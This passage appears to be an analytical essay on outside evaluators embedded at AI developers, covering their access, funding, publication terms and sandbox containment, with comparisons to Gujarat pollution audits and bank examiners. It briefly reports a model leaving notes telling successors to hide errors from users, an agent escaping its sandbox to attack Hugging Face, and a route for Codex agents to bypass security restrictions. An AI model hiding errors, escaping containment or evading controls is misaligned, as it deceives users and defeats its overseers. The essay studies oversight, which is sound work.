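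The restrictions on interviews are the most serious for anyone assessing sandboxes, because engineers often know about exceptions that nobody wrote down. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says employees help an evaluator find its blind spots. An engineer whose company must be involved first may decide to say nothing.

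OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI has not yet done what Altman pledged. Some delay is reasonable, because a company can't responsibly give dozens of outsiders full access in one week. Transluce is due to return in early 2027 with broader access. But OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's project is narrower than the one METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI recently fired,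 calls the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to withdraw quietly. He may be right about the motive, although he has a grievance against the company. The 2027 agreements will be a better test of the pledge than anyone's account of the current ones.

### Apollo's method of testing claims

Apollo's project has a feature that other evaluators could copy. It starts from four statements that evidence could show to be false:

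- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its controls.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. Apollo can publish information it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

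The third claim has a practical basis. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, OpenAI caught GPT-5.6 Sol leaving notes that advised its successors to hide errors from users. Logs may contain similar notes that nobody has found. But no search can prove that a model never attempted subversion, so the useful part of Apollo's answer will be how many records it searched and how.

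The main weakness is that OpenAI helps decide what Apollo tests. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. If the most troubling training run falls outside the agreed period, all four claims could pass without Apollo seeing that run.

The same method would work for a sandbox, though nobody has announced such a project. An evaluator could test the claim that no model in a named training run contacted an outside machine between two dates, or that whenever one did, staff stopped the run within an hour.

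### Which checkers examine sandboxes

Government institutes depend less on a developer's money, but they also need its cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. In 2025, the American institute, CAISI, found flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. This was serious security testing, but of a product for customers rather than a research cluster.

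The auditors due under the White House Accord by 31 December have the most relevant task, because they assess, among other controls, those meant to keep models out of other people's systems. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* notes that the Accord does not specify how to conduct the reviews.

| Checker | Who chose it | Who pays it | What it may see | What it may publish | After a bad finding | Does it examine sandboxes? |
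|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, as in NDTV | Anthropic | Donors and public bodies | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Its findings, with narrow redactions it may dispute | METR can publish but cannot stop the work | It could, but has announced no sandbox test |
| Anthropic's middle tier, as in NDTV | Anthropic | Depends on the evaluator | More than the lowest tier | Its findings, with redactions it may dispute | The evaluator can publish | Depends on the project |
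| Anthropic's lowest tier, as in NDTV | Anthropic | Depends on the evaluator | Material on a narrow question | What Anthropic approves | Anthropic decides | Not in SecureBio's review |
| Accenture at Anthropic, as in Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Limited at first, employee-like later | Probably what Anthropic approves, at first | Unsettled | Possibly, as part of testing safeguards |
| Apollo at OpenAI, as in thezvi | OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed models, periods and questions | Its conclusions, with evidence OpenAI may redact | Apollo can publish | No, though it asks whether OpenAI would notice subversion |
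| METR at OpenAI, as in thezvi | OpenAI | Donors and public bodies | Records of one large training run | Its findings, after redactions | METR can publish | No, though a second project on monitoring is under discussion |
| Transluce at OpenAI, as in thezvi | OpenAI | Unclear | Alignment tests and their results | Nothing about models used only internally | OpenAI decides | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, as in thezvi | OpenAI | Unclear | The inner workings of models in training | Some findings | OpenAI's researchers decide | No |
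| Government institutes, as in OpenAI | Governments, with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | What the developer agrees to share | Varies | The developer fixes the flaw, if it agrees | Sometimes, in products |
| Accord auditors, as in The Indian Express | Each company | Presumably each company | Unspecified | Unspecified | A board committee receives the report | Yes, on a plain reading of the task |

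In every row, the developer either chooses the checker or grants it access, and no checker can order the developer to stop a training run. OpenAI presents its four agreements as support for its Accord commitments, but a company could complete all four without anyone having tested its network boundary.

METR and Redwood's summer review of OpenAI's monitoring was the nearest thing to an outside test of the company's sandbox. CNA reports that the two researchers also found a potential way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their user's full permissions. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. If two people could find such a flaw under those conditions, a longer visit seems worthwhile.

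### Who controls publication

In September Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October, a week before it announced METR's terms.

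Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods and conclusions, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI says it only redacts confidential information and does not want to approve whole reports.

The companies worry most that an evaluator could take valuable secrets to a rival. One proposal would have company employees watch evaluators work, and another would bar an evaluator from working at two AI companies at the same time. METR's team embedded at Anthropic cannot share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

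Developers have good reason to protect their secrets, since a training method can be worth billions of dollars and an evaluator may visit several competitors in a year. But a secret can also be the fact that a reader most needs. For example, a list of the services that connect a sandbox to the outside would help an attacker, but it would also show whether "no live internet access" is accurate. Keeping the whole list secret would protect the company more than the public, so an evaluator could instead publish the number and types of connections without their addresses.

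Readers can judge redactions more easily when they know about them. In the summer review, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that OpenAI had removed something. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw partway through, and METR explicitly noted redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR's October terms at Anthropic are much better.

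An evaluator can also soften its own report. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that, when drafting and redacting, they took into account the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. I find this more troubling than most of the redactions, because an evaluator that needs permission for its next visit will always have some reason to soften its report, and no contract can prevent that.

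### The evaluators' minimum conditions

More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) when it appeared on 18 September. The signatories want every frontier developer to accept at least five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. Developers do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
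2. Several organisations with different expertise take part, and they can say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, and can reach the company's board directly. Redactions are narrow and temporary.
4. The company cannot retaliate against an evaluator over an unflattering conclusion, including through lawsuits or loss of funding.
5. Evaluators get the same relevant access as senior employees doing comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

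Accenture fails the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic. OpenAI's agreements fail the fifth, and Transluce's ban on publishing anything about internal models is hard to reconcile with the third. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting all of them.

Some signatories work for organisations that do evaluations, so they would benefit if developers accepted the conditions. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the letter, and two months later Transluce accepted much narrower terms at OpenAI. That may have been the right decision, because a limited review can still find problems, but it also shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has on its own.

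The first condition may be too weak, because it allows a developer to choose and pay its evaluator as long as the fee does not depend on the result. An experiment in India suggests that this kind of payment can corrupt an audit even without an explicit deal.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The state already required many polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which each plant chose and paid. For two years, the researchers put a randomly selected half of 473 plants under different rules and left the rest under the existing ones.

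At the selected plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians later repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more the closer their readings were to these back-checks.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors at plants still under it reported that 7 per cent broke the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest people doesn't fully explain the difference.

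The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, where a standard deviation measures how much plants' readings typically vary. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

The finding about incentives should carry over to AI, because an auditor that a developer can replace next year has much the same reason to please its client as an auditor in Gujarat. Pooled funding, which Anthropic prefers, would deal with payment, but Anthropic would still choose the evaluator. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so we can't be sure that changing only one of these would work.

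Back-checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could pick 20 connection records at random from the first evaluator's audit and compare them with the running system, or repeat a few of the audit's attacks. The first evaluator would have to work carefully because it wouldn't know which records or attacks would be rechecked.

Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could take the same measurements, but very few organisations can competently attack a frontier developer's sandbox. A random draw might also send an evaluator straight from one company to its closest rival. A government could reduce some of these problems by approving a short list of evaluators for each kind of work and drawing from that list.

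Auditors can also compare a pollution reading with a legal limit, but they have no equivalent for a sandbox. The larger difference is that the regulator in Gujarat could close a polluter's plant after an honest report, while American AI developers face no comparable federal regulator. Better auditors would probably produce more truthful reports about sandboxes, but the experiment gives less reason to expect the sandboxes themselves to improve.

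### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Like an AI developer, a large bank knows far more about its own risks than outsiders do, and an examiner who works there every day can narrow that gap.

METR has much less power over Anthropic than American bank examiners have over banks. The examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. METR sees what Anthropic has agreed to show it, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement.

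An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it as well as who pays it. National banks pay fees that fund their regulator, but they cannot choose the examiner or refuse to pay. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose it. The bank examiner is probably still the more independent of the two.

One advantage METR has over bank examiners is that it can publish its findings, whereas they have to keep most of theirs confidential. METR can't force Anthropic to repair a sandbox, but it can tell customers and legislators if Anthropic doesn't.

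Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and some things would go unreviewed. He is right about the laboratory as a whole, but a sandbox is smaller, and six good people working only on that could learn a lot about it in a month.

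Having many examiners with legal powers does not guarantee effective oversight. Dozens of examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. They had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. A law giving AI examiners the power to stop a training run should therefore also set deadlines for using that power.

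### Channels that do not need the developer's permission

An employee who knows that a sandbox leaks can report it without waiting for an evaluator to ask. California's SB 53 protects employees who do this only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and mainly when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A network engineer who notices an open connection may not qualify. The state's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports suspected illegal conduct, but a badly built sandbox is not necessarily illegal.

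Under financial law, employees who think a company has misled investors about containment can report it to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

Neither law was written with embedded evaluators in mind. SB 53 protects employees who report to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but not those who talk to an outside assessor. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz says the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information-sharing in an outside safety collaboration. Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified, but the remaining staff may well be more cautious about what they tell the new assessors. Legislators could protect any employee who gives truthful information to an evaluator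 the company has let in.

Victims have their own records, which the developer cannot edit. A server log can show when an intruder arrived and what it took, as at Hugging Face, though it may not identify whose agent it was. Developers could make identification much easier by publishing the network addresses their research systems use, so that website owners could search old logs for them. However, logs reveal only escapes that reach someone who is looking, and they don't show when a sandbox nearly failed.

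Mandatory incident reports could cover near misses, but current law mostly doesn't require developers to report them. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes and steals some passwords may meet neither condition. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. A law aimed at containment would require a report whenever a model crosses the stated boundary, even if no one is hurt.

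A lawsuit can force a developer to disclose evidence that no evaluator has an agreement to see. As California's case against OpenAI proceeds, the state can demand relevant logs and internal messages and question employees under oath. A judge may seal much of what the state finds, and the case could take years. By then, OpenAI will have replaced the sandboxes in question.
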